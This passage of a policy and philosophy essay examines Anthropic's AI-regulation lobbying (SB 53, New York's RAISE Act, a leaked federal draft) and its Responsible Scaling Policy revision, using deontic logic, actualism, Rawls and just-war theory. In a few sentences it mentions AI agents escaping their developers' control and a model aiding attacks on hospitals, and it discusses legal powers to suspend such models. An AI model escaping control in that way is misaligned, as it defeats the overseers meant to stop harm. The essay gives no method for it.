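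He also defends SB 53 as a beginning. He says its passage let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in passing an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. If a modest law makes stronger ones easier to pass, it is worth more than its requirements alone. But a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control also made legislators more willing to act in 2026, so SB 53 was not the only thing that made stronger laws easier to pass.

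### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The bill required them to write safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

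Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who works on policy, publicly criticised the bill. He said that its definitions were too broad and unclear, and that the 72-hour reporting deadline was so short that companies would report trivial events. He also said that the state might punish a developer for a faulty safety plan without first giving it a chance to correct the plan. He warned that the state could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

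The bill's author, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only a very small group of companies with enormous resources. He added that courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations, that New York's financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that a short first report would be enough.

Bores was right about smaller companies, and Clark should have checked his claim against the $100 million threshold. Clark's complaints about vague definitions and the deadline are more reasonable, because if "incident" is badly defined, an important warning could get lost among hundreds of unimportant ones. Anthropic doesn't seem to object to a 72-hour deadline in itself, since its own federal draft a year later gave independent evaluators 72 hours to report a risk, although only an imminent and very serious one.

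Anthropic could have asked the governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign the bill with clearer definitions. Once both chambers had passed it, public criticism from a frontier developer was likely only to encourage a veto or a weaker law. Criticism from Anthropic was also unusually useful to the bill's opponents, because they could say that even the safety company didn't like it. So its public stance was probably worse than either saying nothing or offering a conditional endorsement, as it had for SB 1047.

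Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, but the 72-hour deadline stayed. Anthropic then welcomed the law. Many other companies had lobbied Hochul too, and she already had SB 53 as a model, so Anthropic's criticism may have had little influence on the final text.

### The leaked federal draft

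In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI regulations unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The draft bill that leaked four months later would have overridden a good deal of state law.

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarised the bill's terms. Developers would have to test frontier models, disclose the findings and hire independent evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other part of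 the federal government could suspend a model.

Critics objected most to the details. Hashim reported that the judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

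Congress already had another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LawAI had called an earlier version the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrowing how much state law it overrode and strengthening the federal government's powers. Anthropic's draft did the opposite on both points, but Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research.

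The verdict on the draft depends a lot on the baseline.

| Compared with | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|
| No federal law, with state laws still in force | Unclear: adds compulsory outside evaluation but removes state protections |
| The FRONTIER Act | Worse on evaluators and on stopping a model, better on security and automated research |
| The same draft with state laws left as they are | Worse |

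Anthropic had written the draft, so it could have chosen the option in the last row. Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it chose otherwise because some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. That may be true, but a company usually gets less if it opens with that concession.

Cimino also said the draft put Anthropic's published policy framework into legislative language because lawmakers had asked what that would look like, and that it didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state law to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The danger thresholds came from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said courts should be able to act quickly to suspend a model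 in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces.

Mowshowitz thought the promise to revise the draft was better than nothing, but that Cimino had missed what was wrong with the draft. He argued that an unsafe workplace is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. Even the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. The government had in effect done this with Fable 5 in June, in a way he considered terrible. He thought a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court would be much better.

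In December Amodei gave a different argument for involving the courts. He wrote that an agency with a free hand doesn't have to be rigorous and may approve models too easily. If it must justify its decisions to a judge, it has to build a proper case and is often stricter in practice, so a law that sounds lenient can turn out to be strict.

This is plausible for routine decisions that an agency has months to prepare. It is much less convincing when a model is already helping people attack hospitals, because the model keeps running while lawyers prepare the case. A temporary order followed within days by a court hearing would address Mowshowitz's worry and most of Amodei's. The draft was therefore worse than this alternative, even for someone who shares Anthropic's fear that a hostile government would misuse the power.

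Amodei conceded that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the part about state law was too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft because it was a quick effort, not a serious attempt to get a bill passed. He said he would have prepared for a serious attempt, as he had for SB 1047, and would have read every word twice and spent weeks with lawmakers in Washington.

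Amodei says he told his staff to turn the framework into legislative language and that they chose the terms. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of what he wants than many critics assumed. But his explanation doesn't make the draft any better. The congressional staff who received it had no way of knowing that the chief executive hadn't read it, and lawmakers often start from whatever text they already have.

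Nobody can say how much effect the draft would have had if it hadn't leaked. It might have helped members of Congress who wanted to weaken the FRONTIER Act, who could have pointed out that Anthropic was asking for less. Or they might have ignored it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's newer proposals were not well received outside Anthropic. They include mandatory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods when AI is used to build its successors. He now says that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed.

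### Public support and private pressure

A company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists weaken it in private. Suppose a bill would cut catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 0.5 points. A company's endorsement raises the chance to 55%, but its lobbyists also persuade the sponsor in private to remove the audits, which halves the bill's value. The expected benefit falls to 0.275 points. Newspapers will report the endorsement, though the lobbying had a much larger effect.

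Samin believes Anthropic has done this kind of thing. He says that its representatives opposed compulsory safety policies in private meetings with European officials, and that Clark urged Obernolte in December 2024 to override state AI laws. Some of this comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check it. But the leaked draft makes the general suspicion more reasonable, because anyone can compare the text Anthropic's staff were handing out with the company's public position in June.

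Private lobbying can also match a company's public position. In 2025, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* mentioned reports that the White House was annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against its policies. If Amodei is right about the stronger draft of SB 53, the company asked for more in private than in public. Secrecy makes lobbying hard to judge, but it isn't evidence that the lobbying was bad.

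The endorsement and the lobbying are easier to judge as separate decisions, using dated texts. The July 2024 letter on SB 1047 lists what Anthropic wanted, so anyone can compare the list with the bill before and after the letter. A statement that the company "supports strong regulation" is nearly useless for this purpose.

### Motive and merit

A law that makes AI safer can also benefit Anthropic financially. Anthropic was already publishing its safety policy before SB 53 required it, so the law required little more of it while putting new obligations on some competitors. Similarly, a law requiring seat belts in every car benefits a carmaker that already fits them, and it also protects passengers.

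Opponents of regulation object that AI laws are a product of regulatory capture. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a passage blaming "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws like those in California and Colorado. Amodei says he read economic theory about regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that it happens in some industries, but that critics mostly misapply the idea to AI.

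Even if the critics are right about Anthropic's motives, they still have to show that the law is bad. Suppose its lawyers wrote the court procedure purely to protect the company from an administration that was already hostile to it. The procedure could still be good, because a president might use an unchecked power to punish a company for criticising him. It could also leave a dangerous model running for weeks, even if the lawyers cared only about the public. Whichever company drafted the procedure, judging it means reading it and seeing how similar powers have worked elsewhere.

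A company's motive matters when people have to take its word for something. Clark's employer would face the fines, which was a good reason to check his warning about smaller companies against the threshold. The threshold showed that he was wrong, but if he had been right, Anthropic's interest wouldn't have changed that.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models helps it foresee how a law will work in practice, including the bad incentives it may create. He admits that the company has biases but asks critics not to dismiss its views automatically. That is fair, but an outsider can't easily test a forecast that depends on how Anthropic's engineers work, so it makes sense to be more skeptical of it than of a claim about the text of a bill. The same caution applies when Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, predicts that a law will drive investment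 away.

People who disagree about whether Anthropic should exist can agree about much of this record, because a law binds its competitors too. Both sides can regret the hedged letter on SB 1047 and object to evaluators who certify themselves. They are more likely to disagree about SB 53. Someone who believes in the race to the top will be pleased that it makes rivals publish safety policies like Anthropic's, but someone who thinks nobody can yet make very capable AI safe will see little use in publishing them and care mostly about whether a government can stop a model in time.

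## Whether a company that should not exist can still decide rightly

Someone who wants Anthropic to close can still prefer a restricted Mythos to a public one, or a clear letter about SB 1047 to a hedged one. Some people think even this concedes too much. They argue that if Anthropic shouldn't be building frontier AI at all, choosing carefully how to build it is like choosing carefully how to burgle a house, and nobody should call the choice right.

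Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. It is wrong for Anthropic to build frontier AI.
2. Everything Anthropic decides is part of building frontier AI.
3. If an enterprise is wrong, every part of it is wrong.
4. A wrong decision can't also be a right one.

If all four are true, Anthropic can't decide rightly about anything. Many people deny that it is doing wrong, including Carlsmith, who didn't think it should shut down unilaterally. But the objection only matters if they are mistaken, so suppose that it was wrong to found the company and is wrong to keep running it.

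Even if Anthropic should not exist, it doesn't follow that everything it decides is part of that wrong. Training a bigger model obviously would be. But a burglar who finds the homeowner having a heart attack and phones for an ambulance isn't burgling while he makes the call. Telling Congress the truth about a hacking incident is more like the phone call than the burglary.

Suppose the burglar also takes off his boots so that he doesn't wake the children. This is kinder than waking them, but it is also part of the burglary and helps him get away. Much of what a safety-minded AI company does is likewise kinder than the alternative, while also being part of the company's business and helping it succeed.

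Whether a company that should not exist can make a right decision depends on what "right" means. If it means beyond reproach, the critic is correct that the company can't, just as nothing a burglar does during a burglary is beyond reproach. If it means the best available option, the critic can still object that the burglar had the option of leaving. Anthropic's leaders could likewise stop building frontier AI, and if that is their best option, then restricting Mythos in April was worse than restricting it and stopping.

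Critics who think Anthropic is badly wrong still give it advice. After arguing that the company's strategy is deeply flawed, CA23 suggests how the company and its employees could improve their effect on the world. Such advice makes sense only if a company on the wrong course can still make better or worse decisions.

### Duties for people who are doing wrong

If you have hurt a friend, you should apologise, even though you shouldn't have hurt them in the first place. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only if somebody does something forbidden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that such duties are worth having because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do next.

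In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that these duties cause trouble for logic. He described a man called Jones:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

All four sentences can easily be true together, but they produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the usual formal system for reasoning about duties. In that system, "it ought to be that" means roughly "in every ideal world", where an ideal world is one in which everybody does what they should. In every ideal world, Jones goes, and he tells his neighbours if he goes, so he tells them. That means he ought to tell them. But he isn't going, so he also ought not to tell them, and the system doesn't allow conflicting duties.

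One way to remove the contradiction is to read the sentence about staying at home in the same way as the sentence about going, to mean that in every ideal world, if Jones doesn't go, he doesn't tell them. But this makes the sentence empty. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any sentence beginning "if he doesn't go" is automatically true there. On this reading, it is also true that if he doesn't go, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house.

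A critic who judges Anthropic only against an ideal world without Mythos has the same problem. By that standard, "if Anthropic builds Mythos, it ought to keep it from hackers" is true, but so is "if Anthropic builds Mythos, it ought to sell it to hackers". To tell them apart, the critic has to compare worlds that are less than ideal.

James Forrester published a more alarming puzzle in 1984. The law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but it also requires that if he does murder Jones, he does it gently. Smith goes ahead, and the argument runs:

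1. Smith murders Jones, so he ought to murder Jones gently.
2. Nobody can murder gently without murdering.
3. If something ought to happen, then whatever it logically requires ought to happen too.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The rule in the third step is called normative inheritance. It looks harmless, because if you ought to pay your rent on time, you surely ought to pay it. It also follows from the idea of ideal worlds, since if Smith murdered gently in all of them, he would murder in all of them.

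Forrester thought his puzzle might force logicians to give up the rule, which would leave standard deontic logic "in a bad way" (quoted in Jacquette, *Forrester's Paradox*, 2010). Jacquette thought the puzzle was much less deep than that. Robinson, in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (2010), noted that the derivation also needs a principle for dropping adverbs, which takes you from "Smith murders Jones gently" to "Smith murders Jones". Hector-Neri Castañeda called Forrester's puzzle the deepest paradox in deontic logic, according to Joaquin in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Joaquin thinks Forrester simply formulated it badly.

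The inheritance rule also leads to two arguments about Anthropic that are as bad as the one about Smith. Anthropic can't restrict Mythos unless Mythos exists, so by the rule, if Anthropic ought to restrict Mythos, then Mythos ought to exist. A critic who is sure that Mythos ought not to exist could conclude that Anthropic can't have a duty to restrict it. An admirer could argue that anyone who approves of the restriction must be glad that Anthropic built the model.

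Many logicians avoid the problem by treating the duty as conditional. They rank the ways things could go, then compare only those in which the condition holds. For someone who thinks Mythos should never have existed, the ranking might look like this:

| | Smith | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No murder | No Mythos |
| Next | A gentle murder | Mythos, restricted |
| Worst | A cruel murder | Mythos, sold to everyone |

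They write the duty as **O(gentle | murder)**, where O stands for "it ought to be that" and the bar means "given that". This says that the best outcomes that include a murder are those where the murder is gentle. The inheritance rule then yields only **O(murder | murder)**, or "given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones", which is trivial because every outcome being compared includes a murder. A plain duty to murder does not follow, because the best outcome overall has no murder in it.

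Likewise, a critic can accept O(restrict | Mythos exists) without accepting that Mythos ought to exist. An admirer who ranks the restricted Mythos highest accepts the same conditional duty. Whether Anthropic earns any credit for containing a danger it created is a separate question.

It is harder to say when a conditional duty becomes a plain one. Loewer and Belzer argue in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that logicians have to take time into account and can derive a plain duty from a conditional one only in certain circumstances. One natural requirement is that nobody can still prevent the condition. On April 7 nobody could undo the training of Mythos, so Anthropic had a plain duty to keep it from hackers, and deleting it would have been one way to do so. But Smith can still put down the knife, and that is his plain duty.

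Next month's training run is more like the murder. If Anthropic's leaders say that since the company is going to train the model, it ought to train it carefully, their premise is true only because they have chosen to train it. Some logicians would still accept the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system by Carmo and Jones in which something can count as fixed because of what people have decided to do. Smith could then acquire an "actual" duty to murder gently by deciding to murder, although his "ideal" duty would still be not to murder. The encyclopedia's objection is that it isn't clear which kind of duty should guide people's actions. Anthropic's board would face the same problem if its ideal duty was to stop and its actual duty was to be careful.

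Saint Croix and Thomason think Chisholm's puzzle has no single solution, partly because a plain "ought" depends on its context. This seems right about companies. A board discussing whether to continue should not assume the company will build its next model, but engineers discussing how to secure that model have to assume it.

The comparison with gentle murder fails because Smith's gentleness doesn't help him murder anyone else. A company's careful conduct can attract staff, customers and money, just as the burglar's bare feet help him escape. The ranking should include such effects, and sometimes they will reverse it. To reverse it with Mythos, the critic would have to think that the better reputation Anthropic gained was worse than giving the model to every hacker in April.

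### What to do when you won't do the best thing

The wedding guest who would get drunk if he went has a choice that depends on his own later behaviour. The standard example of such a choice is the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith first described in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter adapted in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk.

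| What Procrastinate does | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees and reads the paper | A first-rate job |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job |
| Agrees and never reads it | No job |

Procrastinate could read the paper, but if she agreed to, she never would. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she could perform. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say she should decline, because the student would in fact do better that way.

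Anthropic's strategy of racing and then pausing for alignment research, as CA23 describes it, has the same structure. Racing is like agreeing to read the paper, and pausing is like reading it.

Suppose racing and then pausing would cut catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points compared with stopping now, but racing without pausing would raise it by 4. A possibilist would tell Anthropic to race and pause, because it can. An actualist would first ask whether it would really pause. If the chance of a pause is *p*, the expected change in risk from racing is:

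**−2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 6*p***

Racing is better than stopping only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

Zarkesh gives some evidence about *p*. At Anthropic he was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. He recalls that the company was once unsure whether to do capability research, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to favour pushing towards AI that improves itself. This history suggests that Anthropic would find a reason to keep going. But he also reports that it has recently delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work, so the chance of a pause isn't zero.

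Many philosophers object that actualism excuses bad agents. Under actualism, Professor Procrastinate's laziness exempts her from the reading that a diligent professor would have to do. A company could make the same excuse, arguing that because it will never stop, its only duty is to race more carefully than its rivals.

Jackson and Pargetter answered that Procrastinate still ought to agree and read the paper, and deserves criticism for failing to do both, but they denied that she therefore ought to agree. This means giving up the intuitive principle that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. For example, a doctor who ought to put a patient to sleep and operate shouldn't put the patient to sleep if she is going to leave before operating.

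Actualism also gives a company's leaders only a limited excuse. Actualists take into account what a person would do after making a choice, but they don't let the person treat the choice itself as already settled. If Amodei could stop Anthropic's frontier work tomorrow, and the result would be better than carrying on, an actualist would say he ought to stop it, even if he won't.

Possibilists are the closest to the original objection, because they hold a company to the best course it could follow for the rest of its existence. Suppose that course begins with ending frontier development. Anthropic would still have to keep Mythos away from hackers while it wound down the work, and tell Congress the truth, so even a strict possibilist can call both decisions right. Designing chips for future models would not be part of that course, and neither would releasing Fable 5, however good its safeguards.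 A possibilist could say only that releasing it with safeguards was better than releasing it without them.

*Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, by Cohen and Timmerman, describes two other positions. Securitists ask what you can make sure of by deciding now. If Anthropic doubts that it would pause a year from now, they might tell it to give somebody else the power to enforce the pause. The outside evaluators it has brought in wouldn't be enough if they could only watch and report. Cohen and Timmerman prefer hybridism, one version of which keeps the possibilist standard for moral duty and uses the actualist one for practical advice. Procrastinate would then have a duty to agree and read the paper, but a friend who knew her well could sensibly advise her to decline.

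The dispute between actualists and possibilists is about a person's own future choices. Unlike Procrastinate, a company is made up of many people, and most of them can't close it. A security engineer who protects Mythos from thieves isn't making an excuse when she assumes that Anthropic will carry on, because she doesn't control whether it does. The same assumption would be an excuse if the chief executive made it, since he has much more control.

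### Rawls on practices and the acts within them

John Rawls offered a different way to separate a company from its decisions in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), which distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why we jail people at all, the father talks about protecting the public. A judge has to consider what the man did, while a legislator designing the penal system has to consider what it will achieve.

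Rawls said something similar about promises. You can't excuse breaking a promise merely by saying that breaking it seemed best on the whole, because the point of promising is to give up that excuse. Likewise, a batter in baseball can't ask for a fourth strike by arguing that it would make the game better.

Someone might therefore say that private development of frontier AI is a bad practice, but that Anthropic can still act correctly within it. Rawls didn't think his distinction required anyone to accept their society's practices. He thought people could be as radical as they liked, provided they attacked the practice itself and people's acceptance of it.

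But acting correctly within a practice isn't the same as acting rightly. An American judge in the 1850s who sent an escaped slave back to his owner could have been applying the law correctly, but he still did something terrible. Rawls's examples, punishment and promising, make his distinction look reassuring because most people think those practices are justified. The distinction can't show that an act is right when the practice behind it is bad enough.

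Frontier AI development also isn't much like baseball. Nobody can strike out without the rules of the game, but a company can train a model without any rules. A judge applies laws that other people made, but Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy itself, so even when it follows the policy, a critic can ask whether it should have written a stricter one.

Rawls is more helpful about practices that aren't specific to AI. Promising is a good practice whether or not Anthropic should exist, so someone who wants the company to close can still object that it dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic can't answer that objection just by saying it now prefers flexibility, but it could say that it had published a policy it was free to revise, which is weaker than a promise. Whether that is true depends on what the company wrote and what it led others to expect.

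### Soldiers in an unjust war

Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that whether a war is just and whether soldiers fight it justly are independent questions. Soldiers on the unjust side may kill enemy soldiers, but like soldiers on the other side, they must spare civilians and prisoners. The leaders who started the war are responsible for it. Walzer's examples include the German general Erwin Rommel, who burned Hitler's order to kill enemy soldiers caught behind German lines. People can respect Rommel for this while condemning the war he fought in.

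Walzer thought soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight because they threaten each other and usually have little choice. Governments conscript them, and most of them believe what their governments tell them.

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan denied that soldiers on opposing sides of a war are morally equal. If a bank guard draws a gun on a robber, the robber can't shoot him and claim self-defence. In McMahan's view, a soldier defending his country is like the guard, since he has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. An invader who kills him does wrong, even if the invader never harms a civilian. The invader may be less to blame if he was deceived or would have been shot for refusing to fight, but the killing is still wrong.

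Walzer's reasons don't help an engineer at Anthropic who says that she does her own work well and that her leaders are responsible for the race. Nobody conscripted her, and AI engineers apply for their jobs, earn a great deal, and can usually find other work. At Anthropic, many of them also know the arguments against the company. Walzer's reasons don't help Amodei either, because he is more like the head of a government than a private soldier.

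McMahan's argument supports much of the original objection. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to catastrophic risk and defends the decision by saying it has to stay ahead. If staying ahead doesn't justify the risk, training the model carefully doesn't justify it either. The people who might die never agreed to the risk and did nothing to deserve it. Careful training would then still be wrong, though better than careless training.

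The argument doesn't apply to every decision, though. Restricting Mythos reduced the danger to other people, so it was a good idea whether or not Anthropic should be ahead. Similarly, an invading soldier is right to stop his comrades from shooting prisoners even if the invasion is unjust. McMahan also thought that, for now, the laws of war should give both sides the same rules. Each side usually believes it is in the right, and soldiers whom the law already treats as murderers have less reason to show restraint.

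War is an imperfect comparison because soldiers kill on purpose, while an AI company hopes to kill nobody and puts its own staff at risk as well as strangers. There may also be no just side. If every frontier developer is doing wrong, Anthropic and OpenAI are more like two armies invading the same country, and its people might reasonably hope that the less brutal one wins.

### Soares's argument

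Nate Soares signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which condemns Anthropic as a whole. The day after it came out, he posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under his forum name (So8res, 2026). The post's argument doesn't depend on that judgment. He observes that leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Their excuse for building it is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

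Soares asks whether that makes it moral to build such a technology, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He says he isn't confident what the right thing to do is, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*".

This duty is conditional, like the duty to murder gently, but it doesn't assume that the condition is wrong. If building superintelligence is wrong, changing the circumstances is part of what the builder owes everyone else. If building it is permissible, the builder must still be trying to end the need for it. People who disagree about whether Anthropic should exist can therefore agree that it has this duty.

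The duty is plausible because the excuse depends on the circumstances. If a factory owner says he pollutes the river only because his rivals do, but never asks for a law that would stop them all, his rivals are probably not his real reason.

Anthropic can help change the circumstances by telling the public plainly how dangerous it thinks AI is. Soares thinks it doesn't do this. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to answering was to call the chance that things go wrong "not all that high".

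Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, had been much blunter. He put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent and said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Amodei agrees with Hubinger, he wasted an excellent opportunity to explain why the race should slow down. If he thinks the danger is much smaller, he may have given his honest opinion, and the interview is weaker evidence for Soares's charge.

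Anthropic can also try to change the law. Amodei has explained that it began with transparency because laws written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the worst risks. He lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the company helped to pass. Supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular is the kind of thing Soares is asking for. The RAISE Act is a strange example, since Jack Clark publicly criticised the bill and Anthropic welcomed it only after the governor had negotiated changes. A company doing everything in its power would have handled both that bill and the leaked federal draft differently.

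An agreement among the companies would change the circumstances most directly. Zarkesh thinks OpenAI took an important step towards one when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. He admits that these figures are only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safety filters also matter, and that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits the company. But he worries that Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to almost any measure and be unable to tell whether its real motive was to protect its lead. To meet Soares's standard, Anthropic could publish its own figures, or propose a better measure and accept it even if that meant losing its lead.

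Nobody could literally do everything in their power to change the circumstances. If Anthropic spent all its money and time on campaigning, it would soon have no frontier models, and by its own account it would lose much of its influence. A more reasonable version of the duty is to usually put changing the circumstances ahead of building AI when the two conflict. That is still very demanding, and would be a strong reason, for instance, not to sign a computing contract that made a pause ruinous.

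Soares's criticism is strong because it starts from what the company's leaders say they believe. They can't dismiss it by saying he overestimates the danger, as they could if he relied on his own, gloomier view. If they think AI might kill everyone and that only competition forces them to build it, they should act as though ending that competition were urgent.

But showing that people don't act on their beliefs doesn't show that the beliefs are true. Anthropic's leaders could become consistent by deciding that AI isn't very dangerous, which would appall Soares. A developer whose leaders dismiss the risk of extinction can't fail this test, because they have no belief in the danger to act on. It also isn't always clear whose beliefs count. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, so it is fairer to test Anthropic's conduct against what the company has published and what Amodei has said.

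Anthropic could also reply that staying at the frontier is its way of changing the circumstances. Even CA23 lists as a point in the strategy's favour that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Zarkesh shows that this reasoning can also make it easier to justify compromising on safety, because a company that believes it is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to stay ahead. A company that reasons this way may be acting consistently. To criticise it further, Soares would need evidence beyond the company's own beliefs that its influence has achieved too little to justify the racing.

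## When decisions do bear on whether the company should exist

If Anthropic answers Soares by saying that its place at the frontier helps it change the circumstances, people can test that answer only by looking at what it has done there. So the company's decisions are sometimes evidence for or against the view that it should exist.

Individual decisions bear on whether the company should exist in at least four ways. Staying in the AI race is itself one of Anthropic's decisions. A series of decisions that each look reasonable can lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. The company's past decisions help people predict what it will do when the danger is greatest. And praise for its good decisions may make the company stronger.

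### Choosing to stay in the race

The decision to found Anthropic is in the past, but its leaders choose again to stay at the frontier each time they train a new model. They could choose to stop, so judging whether the company should stop now means judging a decision as well as whether the company should exist.

Anthropic could also stay in business a little behind the frontier. One forum critic guessed that a model 25% worse than the best might not be much less profitable. The critic also thought Anthropic should have to make substantial progress on safety before each advance.

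In his November essay, Amodei accepted that this tension is real. He wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but works better for the leader, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By his account, then, Anthropic gains influence by speeding up the field, and before each new model somebody has to decide whether the influence is still worth the acceleration.

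### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a published rule limiting when it could deploy or even store a model. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could do so only if the model's abilities were well short of the danger thresholds, or if Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

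The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix explains what the company will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

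| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are as good as theirs |
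| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the situation Anthropic seems most likely to face, a close race with a rival that can't show its models are safe. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case. Even the delay promised in the first row could end within a month if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be shorter than that.

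Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy. It had found the danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also said that the government was moving slowly and that one company might be unable to put some later safeguards in place alone. According to a report it cited from the research organisation RAND, nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

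The policy also gives competition as a reason. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic could have nominally kept the old promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It rightly rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. But the successes it reported under the old policy raise doubts about the new one. Anthropic said that having to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model had pushed it to develop better filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on and says are not hard commitments.

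The newsletter essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. An insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The insider wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, but admitted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

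In the comments on a LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over an earlier essay about commitments of this kind. The essay promised to delay AI "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. One reader thought it would be strange if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying", though the essay had warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. Long before the revision, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had said that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause in practice.

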